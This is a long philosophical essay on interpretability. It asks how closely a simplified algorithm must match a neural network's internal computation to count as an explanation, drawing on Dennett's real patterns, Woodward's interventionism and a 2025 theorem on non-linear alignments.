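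The applicant then asks how much debt to pay off to get the loan. Under H, a debt score of 1 would be enough, because 8 + 1 is below 10. The bank tells the applicant this in a letter that doesn't mention the interaction. But the network would compute 8 + 1 + 2 = 11, resulting in another refusal, and only a debt score of 0 would get the loan approved. The error now affects the answer, and the applicant neither knows about it nor has the formula to correct it. A warning that the advice is approximate would not be enough, since the applicant could still pay off most of the debt and be refused a second time.

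## High-level models as real patterns in noise

None of the accounts of idealization specifies how closely a high-level model has to match a network before it describes something real in it. Dennett (1991) proposed a test for this in *Real Patterns*, where he argued that a description captures a real pattern if the description and its exceptions together are shorter than a list of the data. He was asking whether beliefs exist, given that talk of beliefs predicts behavior well but not perfectly, and may not correspond to separate structures in the brain.

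### Six frames and one bar code

Dennett's simplest example is a set of six small pictures, or frames, each made of ten rows of ninety dots. The same program produced them all. In each row it printed ten black dots, then ten white ones, and so on, making five black squares, a pattern Dennett calls bar code. It also added random noise, in amounts that differed for most of the frames.

To send someone an exact copy of a frame, we could state the color of every dot, which takes 900 bits. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. We could also say "bar code, with the following exceptions" and list the wrong dots. If noise has reversed a share p of N dots at random, the list of exceptions takes about N × h(p) bits, where

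h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

Dennett gives the noise ratios but not the costs in the last column, which this formula provides.

| Frame | Noise ratio | Bits needed to list the exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| D | 1% | about 73 |
| B | 10% | about 422 |
| A and C | 25% | about 730 |
| E | 33% | about 823 |
| F | 50% | 900 |

Describing bar code itself takes a few more bits. In frames A to E the total can still be less than 900 bits, so the pattern is real. In frame F, listing the exceptions alone takes as many bits as listing every dot, so mentioning bar code only makes the description longer. Dennett accepts that the pattern is no longer there, although the same program made the frame. He requires only that a shorter description exist, not that anyone has found it.

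He also rules out compressing the sixth frame to a single letter by naming it "F". A system that could name every possible frame of 900 dots would need names up to 900 bits long, so naming the frames would save no space.

How much of the noise we need to describe depends on our purpose. Frames A and C have different wrong dots, but they count as the same if we only care that each is a bar code with 25% noise. The Bactra Review's *Brainchildren*, a review of a later collection of Dennett's essays, points out that random noise is very easy to describe when only its statistics matter, because we can model coin tosses by tossing a coin. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is this kind of description, since it gives the amount of noise but not its location.

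### What a high-level model saves

We can apply the same test to a high-level model. Suppose we carry out 1,000 interchange interventions on a network that answers yes half the time and no half the time. Listing the answers takes 1,000 bits. If the high-level model takes 100 bits to write down and its errors are scattered at random, the model and its exceptions together take 100 + 1,000 × h(p) bits.

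| Share of wrong predictions | Bits for model and exceptions | Saving compared with a list |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 569 | 431 |
| 25% | about 911 | 89 |
| 35% | about 1,034 | −34 |

The model's break-even error rate is just under 32%. An IIA of 90% therefore passes the test easily, 75% passes narrowly, and 65% fails, although 65% is well above chance.

However, the break-even point depends on how many interventions we do. We write the model down just once, so with 10,000 interventions it would break even at an error rate of about 44%, and with a million at over 49%. Given enough data, any model that does better than chance captures a real pattern by this standard, so passing the test doesn't show that a model is a good explanation. The share of the list that the model saves on each new intervention is more informative. It is 53% when the model is wrong 10% of the time, but only 7% when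 it is wrong 35% of the time.

The calculation also assumes that yes and no are equally common. They aren't in the tiny AND network, which matched its high-level model on 26 of 32 swaps. That network outputs "true" after only two of the swaps, and stating which two takes about 9 bits. With the high-level model, which predicts "true" for eight swaps including those two, it takes about 5 bits. The model therefore saves about 4 bits, which is less than it would take to write the model down. On these data, an IIA of 81.25% does not correspond to a real pattern.

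The 100 bits also leave out the alignment. Rotating a layer of 768 units involves almost 300,000 adjustable numbers. If a program chose those numbers to fit the same 1,000 interventions, they could hide many of the model's exceptions. The total would then have to include the bits needed to specify the numbers, for the same reason that Dennett doesn't let a frame's name count as a short description. It is easier to test the finished alignment on new interventions.

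### When the exceptions follow a pattern

Exceptions take fewer bits to list when they are clustered. The three networks from the second section each matched the XNOR circuit on 900 of 1,000 interventions, but the number of bits needed to list their exceptions differs greatly. Suppose it takes 20 bits to state a condition such as "the base contains a face".

| Where the network fails | Circuit | Condition | Remaining exceptions | Total bits |
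|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 100 | none | 469 | 569 |
| On half of the 200 tests with faces | 100 | 20 | 200 | 320 |
| On all 100 tests with the rare symbol | 100 | 20 | 0 | 120 |

The lower totals show that the second and third networks contain a second pattern that partly or fully predicts where the circuit fails. Only experiments can show whether the errors of trained networks are clustered like this. Failing to find a shorter list doesn't prove that the errors are random, since no general method can show that a list has no shorter description.

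Dennett imagines two observers in this situation, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next dot in a series. Jones sees bar code with as much noise as in frame E, and allows for those errors when he chooses his odds. Brown has found some regularity in what Jones calls noise. His description is more complicated, but he is wrong only about 5% of the time. Brown says Jones's pattern is a mere appearance. Jones replies that his pattern can't be an illusion because he is getting rich from it, perhaps richer than Brown, since his simpler method lets him make more bets.

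For Dennett, both patterns are real, and the choice between them depends on how quickly someone can apply each one, how dangerous errors are and how much effort is available. In the network with the rare symbol, Brown's description would clearly be better for most purposes, because 20 extra bits remove every error. But Brown's description keeps Jones's circuit and adds a condition to it, so finding Brown's pattern doesn't show that Jones's was unreal.

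### Gliders in the Game of Life

In Dennett's next example, the lower level is completely known, as it is in an artificial network. The mathematician John Conway's Game of Life takes place on a grid of cells that are either on or off. At each step, a cell will be on if exactly three of its neighbors are on, will stay as it is if exactly two are, and will otherwise be off. Anyone who applies this rule can predict every future state of the grid without error.

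Some arrangements of cells behave like objects. A glider is a group of five cells that reappears one square further along a diagonal after four steps. An arrangement called an eater can destroy a glider in four steps and then restore its own shape. No cell moves, but we can predict large regions of the grid without calculating each cell by treating gliders as moving objects. These predictions need qualifications such as "provided nothing gets in the way", because stray cells can break a glider. On a grid of about ten trillion cells, enough gliders and eaters could form a computer that plays chess. An observer who recognized the computer could predict how the grid will change by working out a good chess move.

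The same trade-off exists between a network's weights and a high-level model. Dennett grants that a lower-level description will eventually predict more of what counts as noise in a higher-level one. He argues that this is no reason to abandon the higher-level description, because the more accurate predictions can take far too much computation.

This is a good defense of using an imperfect high-level model, but it doesn't establish explanatory autonomy. Dennett also says that when predictions conflict, those from the physical level override the others. The fact that a high-level model saves effort can't show that lower-level details would add nothing to an explanation if we could get them without effort. We can show this separately for a glider that meets no obstacle, because the positions of distant cells make no difference to where it goes. If the glider hits stray cells, however, those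 cells belong in the explanation.

### Two further requirements

Compression alone is a weak requirement, so later philosophers have added others. In *Every Thing Must Go* (2007), James Ladyman and Don Ross turned Dennett's idea into a general account of what exists, in which a real pattern must also be projectible and non-redundant. Nefdt (2026) builds on their account in *Patterns and Linguistic Reality*.

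A projectible pattern supports predictions beyond the data in which someone found it. A model that summarizes 1,000 interventions on pictures of shapes and faces but fails on the next 1,000 has not captured such a pattern. Projectibility also depends on the range of cases, since a circuit might be projectible to new faces but not to arrows.

A non-redundant pattern predicts something that other patterns don't already predict. Suppose we joined the XNOR circuit and the column-addition algorithm into one large model of two unconnected networks. The joint model would be shorter than a list of both networks' outputs, and it would predict new outputs, but the two separate models already predict those, so the joint model would not be a further real pattern.

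The non-redundancy requirement is reasonable only if it compares a high-level model with other descriptions that are about as short. Without that limit, no high-level model would qualify, because running the network itself predicts all its outputs. With it, the patched circuit, which is hardly any longer than the XNOR circuit, could make the XNOR circuit redundant for the network with the missing weight, unless the XNOR circuit predicts new kinds of objects better.

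The philosopher Kate Stanton argued in 2025 that criteria of this type still admit too much. As Nefdt reports, she showed that a map of train routes from Liverpool Central could satisfy his formal conditions for patterns in language, with stations as states and probabilities assigned to the routes between them. Nefdt replies that a language is a pattern in what a community of speakers does, so a train map with a similar form isn't a language. His reply seems right, but it means that the formal conditions are not enough, because one also has to say what the pattern is a pattern in. For a high-level model of a network, the alignment specifies this, and interventions test whether the alignment is correct.

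### Grammar in language models

A 2026 exchange in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* also concerned whether a pattern is in a system's behavior or in its workings. Futrell and Mahowald (2026) argue in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models* that language models learn a good deal of grammar, though nobody builds it into them. One of their examples is a test of GPT-2, a 2019 model, on sentences like "The keys to the cabinet are on the table". GPT-2 gave the correct verb a higher probability than the incorrect one in all cases with a plural subject and in 79% of cases with a singular subject. People produce the right verb in about 85% of such sentences. The rule that verbs agree with their subjects therefore describes both GPT-2 and people imperfectly.

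Futrell and Mahowald treat grammatical notions such as "subject" as real patterns in Dennett's sense. These notions let us summarize and predict what speakers and models do, even if no brain or network contains a hard-wired rule for subjects.

In a commentary on Futrell and Mahowald, Nefdt and Ladyman accept that an approximate and incomplete model can still capture a real pattern. They judge a model by whether it captures modal structure, meaning what would happen under different conditions as well as what does happen. In a separate article, *Are AI language models scientific models of language?*, they apply the same standard to language models and call them good models of some aspects of language in so far as they capture its modal structure.

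They object that Futrell and Mahowald don't say whether the patterns are in the sentences people produce or in the minds that produce them. They also think the comparison with Dennett may be the wrong way round. In the Game of Life, complicated objects emerge from simple, exact rules. If language works like that, formal grammar could be the underlying rule, and the messy statistics could emerge from it.

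Raphaël Millière, in another commentary on Futrell and Mahowald, argues that "real pattern" is too weak a term for what mechanistic research can find. Many statistical regularities are real patterns, but an algorithm specifies the steps by which a system gets from input to output, and interchange interventions can test those steps. For example, if a language model uses a variable for the number of the subject, changing that variable from plural to singular should change the verb to match. Millière proposes that algorithms are the class of real patterns that correctly predict the results of interventions. To prevent arbitrary matches, he would allow only fairly simple alignments and require the algorithm's predictions to hold for new interventions and unfamiliar inputs.

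In their reply, *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), Futrell and Mahowald say beliefs are a better comparison than the Game of Life. Most people believe the moon is not made of cheese without ever having thought about it, so there is probably nothing in their heads that consistently corresponds to that belief. The belief still helps predict what they will say. Futrell and Mahowald think the objects of linguistic theory plausibly work the same way, as tidy descriptions of something much messier.

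They welcome Millière's proposal but doubt its results will be clear-cut. A method that is too flexible can find structure that isn't there, but researchers who require a circuit to implement a rule exactly will not find one in a brain or a large network. They expect that researchers may have to accept "shades of gray" about which algorithm a model uses.

Their reply is convincing for beliefs, but it defends a weaker claim than people usually make with a high-level model. Saying only that GPT-2's verbs tend to agree with their subjects doesn't require locating anything inside GPT-2. Proposing an algorithm with an alignment adds the claim that a particular part of the activity does a particular job, which can be false even if every prediction about verbs is right. An imperfect score on Millière's test is compatible with Futrell and Mahowald's shades of gray, since it measures how often that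 part does the job.

### Prediction and causation

Some readers of a draft of Dennett's paper thought it implied that beliefs don't cause anything. Dennett replied that whoever finds a predictive pattern of this kind has thereby found a causal power, whose effects can be tested by changing variables. His example is a "Free Lunch" sign in a restaurant window. The sign would attract more people in New York than in Tokyo, and changing its meaning would affect the size of the crowd more than changing the color of its letters.

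The example supports him because it includes the changes, and compression alone would not be enough. Suppose we add a unit to the hand-built network from the first section that records whether the left pair match, but has no connection to any later unit. We can predict the network's answer every time from this record and the verdict on the right pair, so a description that uses the record compresses the observed answers very well. But copying a different value into the unit doesn't change the answer.

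If we aligned B₁ with this unit and chose bases and sources at random, the circuit would wrongly predict a changed answer in half of the swaps. With an IIA of 50%, it would not shorten a description of the swap results. A compressed description of observations therefore supports predictions about a system left alone, while a compressed description of intervention results supports a causal claim, at least about interventions of that type.

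Even then, different processes can produce the same pattern. Dennett made a second set of frames in which black dots were scattered around five positions, thickest at the center of each. He then repeatedly picked three vertically adjacent dots and gave them all the color of the majority. Black bars with fairly sharp edges gradually appeared, although no step specified a bar. He thought beliefs might arise like this, from many small processes whose combined effect looks orderly. Fodor held that the orderly pattern must exist in a purer form in the brain, with noise added to it.

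A trained network might likewise contain a clean algorithm that other activity sometimes disrupts, or many small contributions that add up to something close to the algorithm. The exceptions can help distinguish these cases. In the second set of frames, edges often appear one dot out of place, which almost never happens in the first. Dennett thinks it can still be rational to describe both sets as bar code. That seems fair for someone who only wants to predict the dots, but a researcher who wants to change one step of a computation needs to know whether there is a separate step to change.

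### Whether there is a fact about which algorithm runs

Dennett claims that two rival patterns can be equally real even when they make different predictions. He imagines Brown and Jones interpreting Ella's beliefs and desires. They usually agree, but sometimes only one of them correctly predicts what she will do. Neither finds a pattern in his own failures that would let him improve, and each calls those failures noise. Dennett says there may then be no deeper fact about which of them has described her real beliefs. In a footnote, he applies this to computers. Two people can agree on everything a device will do but disagree about which program it is running and which outputs are errors. Dennett writes that the question of which program it really is "has no answer."

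This fits the network with the missing weight. Once we know all its answers, further interventions can't help us choose between the XNOR circuit with mistakes and the patched circuit without any, because the two descriptions differ only in which answers count as errors.

Other rivals differ in ways that interventions can detect. In the network that Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained on the pairs task, the XNOR circuit and the algorithm that carries forward the first object's identity were both real patterns in the answers, but only the circuit was also a real pattern in the results of the interchange interventions. Dennett's argument is about observers who ignore such details to make quick predictions, but researchers studying a network don't have to ignore them. Interventions can rule out some rivals, though others can remain, including different alignments that score equally well.

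A tie between imperfect models can also be informative. Suppose two models are each wrong on 100 of 1,000 interventions, but never on the same ones. Describing either model with its exceptions takes 569 bits, so compression gives no reason to prefer one over the other. But the models disagree on only 200 interventions, and whenever they agree, both are right. Writing down both models takes 200 bits, and saying which is right in each disagreement takes another 200. The combined description is 400 bits, shorter than either model with its own exceptions, even if nobody can predict which model will be right in a given disagreement.

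In that case it would be a mistake to choose one model and call the rest noise. The network might contain two processes that usually give the same answer, and when they differ, sometimes one determines the output and sometimes the other. Researchers could test this on the 200 disputed interventions by disabling the parts aligned with each model in turn. If disabling either set of parts consistently produced the other model's answer, there would be a fact about what the network runs, and it would involve both algorithms.

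## Autonomy as a matter of degree

A high-level model can make most, but not all, of a network's lower-level detail irrelevant. If explanatory autonomy depends on what we can safely leave out, it should come in degrees, and a model that mispredicts the effects of some interventions could still have a good deal of it. We can develop this view from Woodward's interventionism, which counts X as a cause of Y if some intervention on X would change Y. Many causal claims about the same event pass this minimal test, so Woodward adds further standards for choosing among them.

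### Stability, proportionality and conditional irrelevance

A causal relationship is stable to the extent that it would continue to hold if background conditions changed. *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'* (Franklin-Hall, 2014) uses the example of a pigeon trained to peck at anything red. A red target makes the pigeon peck only if there is enough light and the nerves from its eyes are intact. The fewer such conditions a relationship needs, the more stable it is.

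Proportionality concerns how fully a causal claim captures what the outcome depends on. Suppose a pigeon pecks at a scarlet target. Woodward is inclined to accept that the scarlet color caused the pecking, since the pigeon would not have pecked at a blue target. But he prefers the claim that the red color caused it, because the first claim omits that the pigeon would have pecked at any other shade of red too. He thinks that, other things being equal, we should choose the explanation that more fully represents the pattern of dependence.

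This rule favors high-level explanations less than one might expect. A chart showing whether the pigeon pecks at each shade of every color represents the dependence as fully as the word "red" does. The chart is accurate, though it makes needless distinctions. Woodward accepts this and says that proportionality permits the coarser description but does not require it.

Conditional irrelevance explains why the coarser description loses nothing. Lower-level variables are conditionally irrelevant to an outcome when both they and the high-level variables affect it, but changing the lower-level ones makes no further difference once an intervention has fixed the high-level ones. Changing the target from scarlet to blue stops the pecking, but changing it from scarlet to crimson doesn't, so the exact shade is irrelevant given that the target is red. Similarly, once we fix a gas's temperature and volume,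 the positions of its molecules make almost no difference to its pressure.

Woodward ties autonomy to this condition because it directly concerns whether lower-level detail adds anything further. A relationship can be very stable and still omit details that matter, and the color chart is fully proportional although it omits nothing. The condition is also stronger than multiple realizability, which requires only that different lower-level states can realize the same high-level value. The adding network that lost long carries satisfied multiple realizability but not Woodward's condition, because the strength of a carry sometimes affected the answer.

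### Whether the most detailed account always wins

Interventionists measure the depth of an explanation by how many questions it answers about what would have happened if things had been different. In *Explanatory Depth*, Weslake (2010) argues that this measure always favors fundamental physics. An explanation that follows every molecule in a gas relies on laws that hold in all physically possible situations, whereas the ideal gas law holds only in some. Any question about pressure or temperature corresponds to some question about molecules, so the molecular account contains all the information in the gas law.

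Franklin-Hall agrees that high-level explanations are "uniformly impoverished" by this standard, and doubts that proportionality can justify them. Suppose the variable for the target's color has only two values, scarlet and cyan. The pigeon pecks at scarlet and not at cyan, so each value corresponds to a different response, yet this description is at least as specific as the one that proportionality was supposed to reject. If the variable must instead cover every possible cause of pecking, the explanation becomes too general. The best explanation would be that the pigeon saw red, or received food, or felt a tickle under its chin, or had its brain stimulated, which tells us very little about what actually happened.

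Woodward revised his definition of proportionality in response. Under the new definition, the scarlet and cyan variable does worse than "red" because it leaves out every other color. The long list of causes does badly because it merges variables that can change independently. A blindfold would block the effect of red targets but not of tickling, and only an explanation that keeps the two causes separate can represent this.

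Woodward replies to the main objection partly by saying that we should compare only explanations that someone can produce. Richard Feynman said in the 1950s that he did not understand superconductivity, although he had helped create the theory from which it presumably follows. Woodward also argues that a high-level explanation need only be no worse than a more detailed one, and that conditional irrelevance is enough for that. If we could derive the behavior of a gas from its molecules, the derivation would show that most of the molecular detail made no difference.

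The appeal to what we can produce is weak for artificial networks. Anyone with the weights can calculate the effect of any intervention, and Woodward says that a derivation can count as produced even if people can't follow it. The most detailed account of a network is therefore usually available, so the case for autonomy has to rest on conditional irrelevance.

Weslake argues that high-level explanations can be deeper than physical ones because they apply to more possible systems. The ideal gas law, for example, would hold whether molecules obeyed Newton's laws or quantum mechanics. Woodward replies that the law would also hold if little men moved the molecules in the right way, and that this possibility adds nothing to the explanation of real gases. By the same reasoning, the fact that many possible networks could run the XNOR circuit perfectly doesn't help explain the answers of a network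 that runs it badly.

Other philosophers look for a compromise between detail and generality. Blanchard (2020), in *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem*, defends interventionism on the grounds that moderately abstract explanations strike the right balance. Franklin-Hall, in *The Causal Economy Approach to Scientific Explanation*, favors abstract explanations that still cite what made the event stable. Both proposals suggest that losing some detail can be worthwhile, but we still need a way to find out how much of a network's omitted detail matters.

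### Two networks with the same score

Woodward does not discuss neural networks. The following analysis extends his condition to interchange interventions, using invented numbers.

Suppose two networks calculate parcel postage in stamps, and the same high-level model H is meant to explain both. H has a variable W for the parcel's weight class, which is 1 for parcels up to 1 kg, 2 for those up to 2 kg, and so on up to 4. In H, the postage is W stamps, plus two more if the parcel is going abroad. Researchers test each network with 1,600 swaps of the activity aligned with W, 100 for every combination of base class and source class. The base and source belong to the same weight class in 400 of these swaps (same-value swaps) and to different classes in the other 1,200 (different-value swaps).

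The uneven network outputs one stamp more than H predicts for a quarter of the parcels in every weight class. The extra stamp depends on the activity aligned with W, so swapping that activity transfers the extra stamp along with the weight class. The uniform network outputs five stamps instead of four for every parcel in the heaviest class, and otherwise agrees with H.

| | Uneven network | Uniform network |
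|---|---|---|
| Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) | 75% | 75% |
| Same-value swaps that H mispredicts | 100 of 400 | 100 of 400 |
| Different-value swaps that H mispredicts | 300 of 1,200 | 300 of 1,200 |
| Same-value swaps that change the network's price | 150 of 400 | 0 of 400 |

Only the last row shows the difference. If we replace one parcel's activity with that of another parcel in the same class, the uneven network changes its price whenever it overcharges one of the two and not the other, which happens in 37.5% of cases. W stays the same in these swaps, so something beneath it must be affecting the price. The uniform network never changes its price in these swaps. H still mispredicts the price in a quarter of them, because it is wrong about the heaviest parcels whether or not we intervene.

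Different-value swaps provide the same information if we compare several sources from one class on the same base. With a domestic parcel as the base, the uniform network outputs a price of five stamps for every source from the heaviest class. H wrongly predicts four, but its variables are adequate, and changing one number in H makes it exact. In the uneven network, some sources from the heaviest class produce a price of four and others produce five. No rule that assigns one price to each combination of weight class and destination can match more than 75% of these swaps.

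Only the uneven network's failures therefore count against autonomy. The uniform network shows that H is false, but we can correct H without knowing anything beneath W. This is a problem for the argument that an imperfect match refutes autonomy, because that argument treats both networks alike. It is equally a problem for using an IIA of 75% to measure how autonomous a model is.

IIA, as Geiger, Wu and colleagues define it, pools both kinds of swap. Reporting it separately for each kind would still give the two networks identical scores. Half of the 150 changes in the uneven network remove an extra stamp, so they count as successes under IIA. To tell the networks apart, researchers would have to compare the swapped output with the network's original output as well as with H's prediction. Causal scrubbing, a testing method published in 2022 by the AI safety organization Redwood Research, comes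 closer to this. It replaces activity with activity from other inputs that are equivalent under a hypothesis, and measures how much the network's performance drops.

Same-value swaps are not sufficient by themselves. If the swapped activity had no influence on the price, the swaps would never change it, but W would explain nothing. Woodward's definition excludes this case by requiring the high-level variable to make a difference, which different-value swaps can test. Same-value swaps also test only the detail inside the part aligned with W. Researchers could look for relevant detail elsewhere by keeping the source fixed and comparing bases that have the same values for all of H's variables.

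Swaps also can't show that Woodward's full condition holds, because it covers every lower-level state consistent with the value of W, and swaps use only states that occur on real inputs. The hand-built network from the first section passes every same-value swap but fails on values that real inputs don't produce. Woodward allows weaker forms of irrelevance that hold only within a large range of values, including the most likely ones, and swaps are better suited to testing those.

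### Changing the variables

The uneven network counts against autonomy only if we keep W. Suppose the parcels it overcharges are exactly those within 250 g of the top of their class. Then the network's limits are 0.75 kg, 1.75 kg and so on, with a fifth class for parcels above 3.75 kg. A high-level model with these limits would match the network perfectly, and the exact weight would be irrelevant once we knew the new class. Lower-level detail mattered because H's boundaries were in the wrong places.

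Christian List's chapter in *Levels of Explanation* (Robertson and Wilson, eds., 2024) discusses one understanding of levels, in which each level sorts possibilities into groups, and descriptions at that level can distinguish between groups but not within them. A level is higher than another if its grouping is strictly coarser. The old and new weight classes overlap, and neither grouping is coarser than the other, so correcting H in this way doesn't mean moving to a lower level. List emphasizes that many levels are not ordered relative to each other.

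However, a new grouping is easy to invent. Robertson and Wilson point out in their introduction that any arbitrary choice of details to omit produces a level of description in this sense. Conditional irrelevance gives a reason to prefer some groupings, because it requires that differences within a group not affect the outcome. It would still allow a grouping that listed every overcharged parcel individually, so the new variable must also be reasonably simple.

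List also argues that levels can be independent in a stronger sense: lower-level facts can determine all the higher-level ones even if the higher-level language can't be translated into the lower-level one. But his argument assumes infinitely many lower-level possibilities. A network on a computer has a finite number of states, and an alignment already specifies which of them correspond to each high-level value. High-level models of networks therefore seem unlikely to have this kind of independence.

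Angela Potochnik is more skeptical and, as Robertson and Wilson report, would reject the whole framework of levels. Weslake describes one of her examples, about the evolution of a trait. A genetic explanation ignores the organism's visible traits and a phenotypic explanation ignores its genes, so neither provides the basis for the other. Woodward can accept this, since he uses "level" only as shorthand for local claims about conditional irrelevance. We likewise don't need to decide which level a model of a neural network belongs to before asking whether the details the model leaves out affect the network's output.

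Sometimes the best solution is to add a little lower-level detail to the existing model. Suppose the extra stamp depends on a single hidden unit that is active for a quarter of the parcels in every class, for no reason anyone can describe. An explanation that cites the weight class, the destination and this unit would be exact. Woodward recommends such mixed explanations in psychology, where he thinks facts about the brain often matter even after we fix the psychological variables. But if the extra stamp depended on a complicated interaction among thousands of units, we would have to put back most of the detail that H was supposed to make unnecessary.

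The rate of changed prices could be 37.5% in all of these cases, so it can't be a complete measure of autonomy. It measures how often the omitted detail matters, but not how much detail we would need to add. A model that fails more often could be more autonomous in practice if adding one variable corrected all its failures, while a model that fails less often needed thousands.

### How much irrelevance is enough

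Woodward doesn't set a minimum degree of irrelevance. He accepts that complete irrelevance may be uncommon and says that scientists often settle for detail that is almost irrelevant. In his gas example, the exceptions are a set of molecular arrangements with measure zero, which roughly means that a randomly chosen arrangement has no chance of being one of them. Ignoring them is harmless for almost any purpose. A trained network's exceptions are more likely to occur at a rate such as 1% or 10%.

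Suppose the uneven network's rate of changed prices fell from 37.5% to 1%. A post office that wanted to explain its total revenue could probably ignore whatever still mattered beneath W, but a customer who wanted to know why one parcel cost three stamps instead of two could not if that parcel was an exception. Woodward designed his standards mainly for repeatable patterns rather than single events, so he could say they apply to the post office's question and not the customer's. That restriction is reasonable, but he would already be using the purpose of the explanation to decide how much irrelevance is enough.

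The degree to which omitted detail is irrelevant also depends on the outcome being explained. Given the thermodynamic variables, quantum detail is irrelevant to much of a gas's behavior, but Woodward notes that explaining the gas's specific heat requires quantum mechanics. For the uneven network, we could ask only whether a domestic parcel costs at least three stamps. Parcels in class 1 never do and those in classes 3 and 4 always do, so the omitted detail matters only in class 2. The rate of changed answers then falls from 37.5% to about 9%, although the network and H are the same as before.

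A finer outcome can have the opposite effect. The uniform network might always charge five stamps for the heaviest parcels but be more confident about some of them than others. If we want to explain its confidence, detail beneath W matters. But we can't secure autonomy just by making the outcome coarser. If we ask only whether a parcel costs at least one stamp, neither its exact weight nor its weight class matters, so H explains nothing about that outcome.

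Once we have chosen the outcome, the variables and the set of swaps, the rate at which omitted detail changes the answer is a fact about the network. We can also compare networks without knowing anyone's purpose. If two networks need the same amount of added detail, the one whose omitted detail matters less often is closer to conditional irrelevance. Woodward similarly concedes that benefits and drawbacks influence which small factors scientists leave out, but insists that how small or rare those factors are also reflects what nature is like.

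The threshold is different, because any value above zero allows some cases in which the detail matters, and someone may need to explain those cases. Potochnik (2010) argues that the explanatory role of causes with small effects changes when we consider how people use explanations to communicate. If so, a threshold of 1% could be right for the post office's managers but wrong for the engineers who have to find the fault. A threshold of zero can be justified without appeal to anyone's purpose, but it would exclude even the uneven network with a 1% rate, along with many of the explanations that Woodward wants to defend.

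## Why a perfect match would not settle the question

All five views judge a high-level model against a perfect match and disagree about how much falling short matters. But even a perfect match, in which a network agrees with an algorithm on every interchange intervention, may not single out that algorithm. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly mild assumptions and with no restrictions on the alignment, a network that solves a task is a perfect match for every algorithm that solves it.

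### A perfect match with the wrong circuit

The hand-built network for the pairs task shows how this can happen. When every object is 0 or 1, a second circuit gives the same output as the XNOR circuit on all sixteen inputs, but it compares objects across the pairs instead of within them. Its variable V is the XNOR of A₁ and A₃, W is the XNOR of A₂ and A₄, and the output is the XNOR of V and W. Both circuits output 1 exactly when the number of 1s in the input is even. The network clearly compares objects within pairs, since its first hidden layer subtracts x₂ from x₁ and x₄ from x₃, and no unit compares x₁ with x₃.

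As it stands, the network can't match the rival under any alignment of its hidden layers. The inputs (0,0,0,0) and (1,1,0,0) both leave every hidden unit at 0, so copying hidden activity from either has the same effect. But V is 1 for the first input and 0 for the second, so the rival predicts different effects.

Now suppose we add two units to the first hidden layer, one that copies x₁ and one that copies x₃. Neither connects to later units, so they can't affect any answer. But the layer now contains enough information to work out all four inputs, so we can recode its state as the values of V, W, A₁ and A₂. Each of the sixteen possible sets of values corresponds to exactly one combination of inputs. To swap V, we recode the base run's state, replace V with its value from the source run, and convert the result back into activity.

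If the base is (1,1,1,0), then V is 1, W is 0 and the answer is no. Swapping in V = 0 from the source (1,0,0,1) makes V and W both 0, so the rival predicts yes. The recoded state corresponds to the input (1,1,0,0), for which the network outputs yes. Every other swap also succeeds, because the new state always corresponds to a real input and the network gives the correct output for all real inputs. The IIA is therefore 100%.

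However, the alignment itself makes the comparison across pairs. It works out the input from the layer's activity, finds the third object that would give V the required value, and writes in the activity the network would have had with that object in the input.

### The theorem and its proof

Sutter and colleagues make five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as sentences are.
2. No two inputs produce the same activity in any layer, so every layer retains full information about the input.
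3. In every layer, each possible output has some state that would lead to it.
4. The algorithm's variables fit into the network's layers in the order in which the algorithm computes them, with one coordinate for each variable and at least one coordinate to spare in every layer.
5. The network answers every input correctly.

The rival failed on the original hand-built network because that network violates the second assumption. Larger networks usually seem to satisfy it. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random starting weights almost surely satisfy it, if one ignores rounding. They accept that the third assumption can fail in theory, but cite evidence that language models can in practice produce all their outputs.

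The proof builds the alignment one layer at a time, starting from the input, which needs no recoding. Layers that hold none of the algorithm's variables can also stay unchanged. In a layer that does hold a variable, the alignment puts the variable's value in one coordinate and uses the spare coordinates to preserve any information about earlier variables that later steps need. This is possible because the layer's activity still identifies the input.

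A swap may then produce a combination of coordinates that no input produces. Whoever constructs the alignment can choose which activity that combination stands for, and so can pick activity that makes the rest of the network produce the output the algorithm predicts. The third assumption guarantees that such activity exists. Repeating this for each layer gives a perfect match on all interchange interventions, including those that copy values from runs that were themselves altered. Sutter and colleagues call such an alignment a form of extreme overfitting, because constructing it requires complete knowledge of the network and of every state an intervention might create.

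### Aligning networks that cannot do the task

The theorem doesn't show that anyone could find such an alignment, so Sutter and colleagues tried to learn some by gradient descent. They compared three kinds of alignment, which used whole neurons, rotations, or non-linear recodings computed by a second neural network that is reversible by design. They measured IIA on interventions they had not used to train the alignments.

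The first experiment used a network trained on the pairs task. With rotations, the match with the XNOR circuit was much worse in the third layer than in the first two, which might suggest that the network had finished using the two comparisons by then. With non-linear alignments, the match was nearly perfect in all three layers, so it no longer gave evidence about where the comparisons take place. The most flexible alignment reached an IIA of over 80% even when the network had random, untrained weights.

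The second experiment used language models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million adjustable weights. The models had to complete sentences in which two people find something and one gives it to the other. The proposed algorithm has a variable for which of the two names is repeated as the giver, and it outputs the other name. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million weights learned the task. But with non-linear alignments, models of every size matched the algorithm perfectly before they were trained. A model with random weights doesn't work out who receives the object, so the alignment must have learned to do it.

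The largest model began to solve the task after about 3,000 training steps, but the most flexible alignment gave a nearly perfect match at every stage of training. The match under rotations rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy. This makes rotations look like the better test, although Sutter and colleagues say they can't justify that intuition formally. The IIA under rotations also sometimes exceeded the model's accuracy, so even a rotation may learn some of the task.

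In practice, a flexible alignment can make a wrong algorithm fit, but not always, and the fit may not extend to new cases. For the algorithm that carries forward the identity of the first object in the pairs task, even the non-linear alignments stayed at about 50%. Further tests suggested that the network retained the object's identity but that the alignment network was too small to use it. When the test sentences for the language models contained names absent from training, the IIA was low.

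### Accepting the match but not the explanation

Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised a similar worry long before the 2025 theorem. They argued that if running a computation requires only some mapping from physical states to computational states, that requirement is trivial to meet. David Chalmers replied that a system must also have separate parts with the right causal relations between them. Geiger, Harding and Icard read the theorem as a stronger version of Putnam and Searle's argument, because the matches it guarantees respect causal relations.

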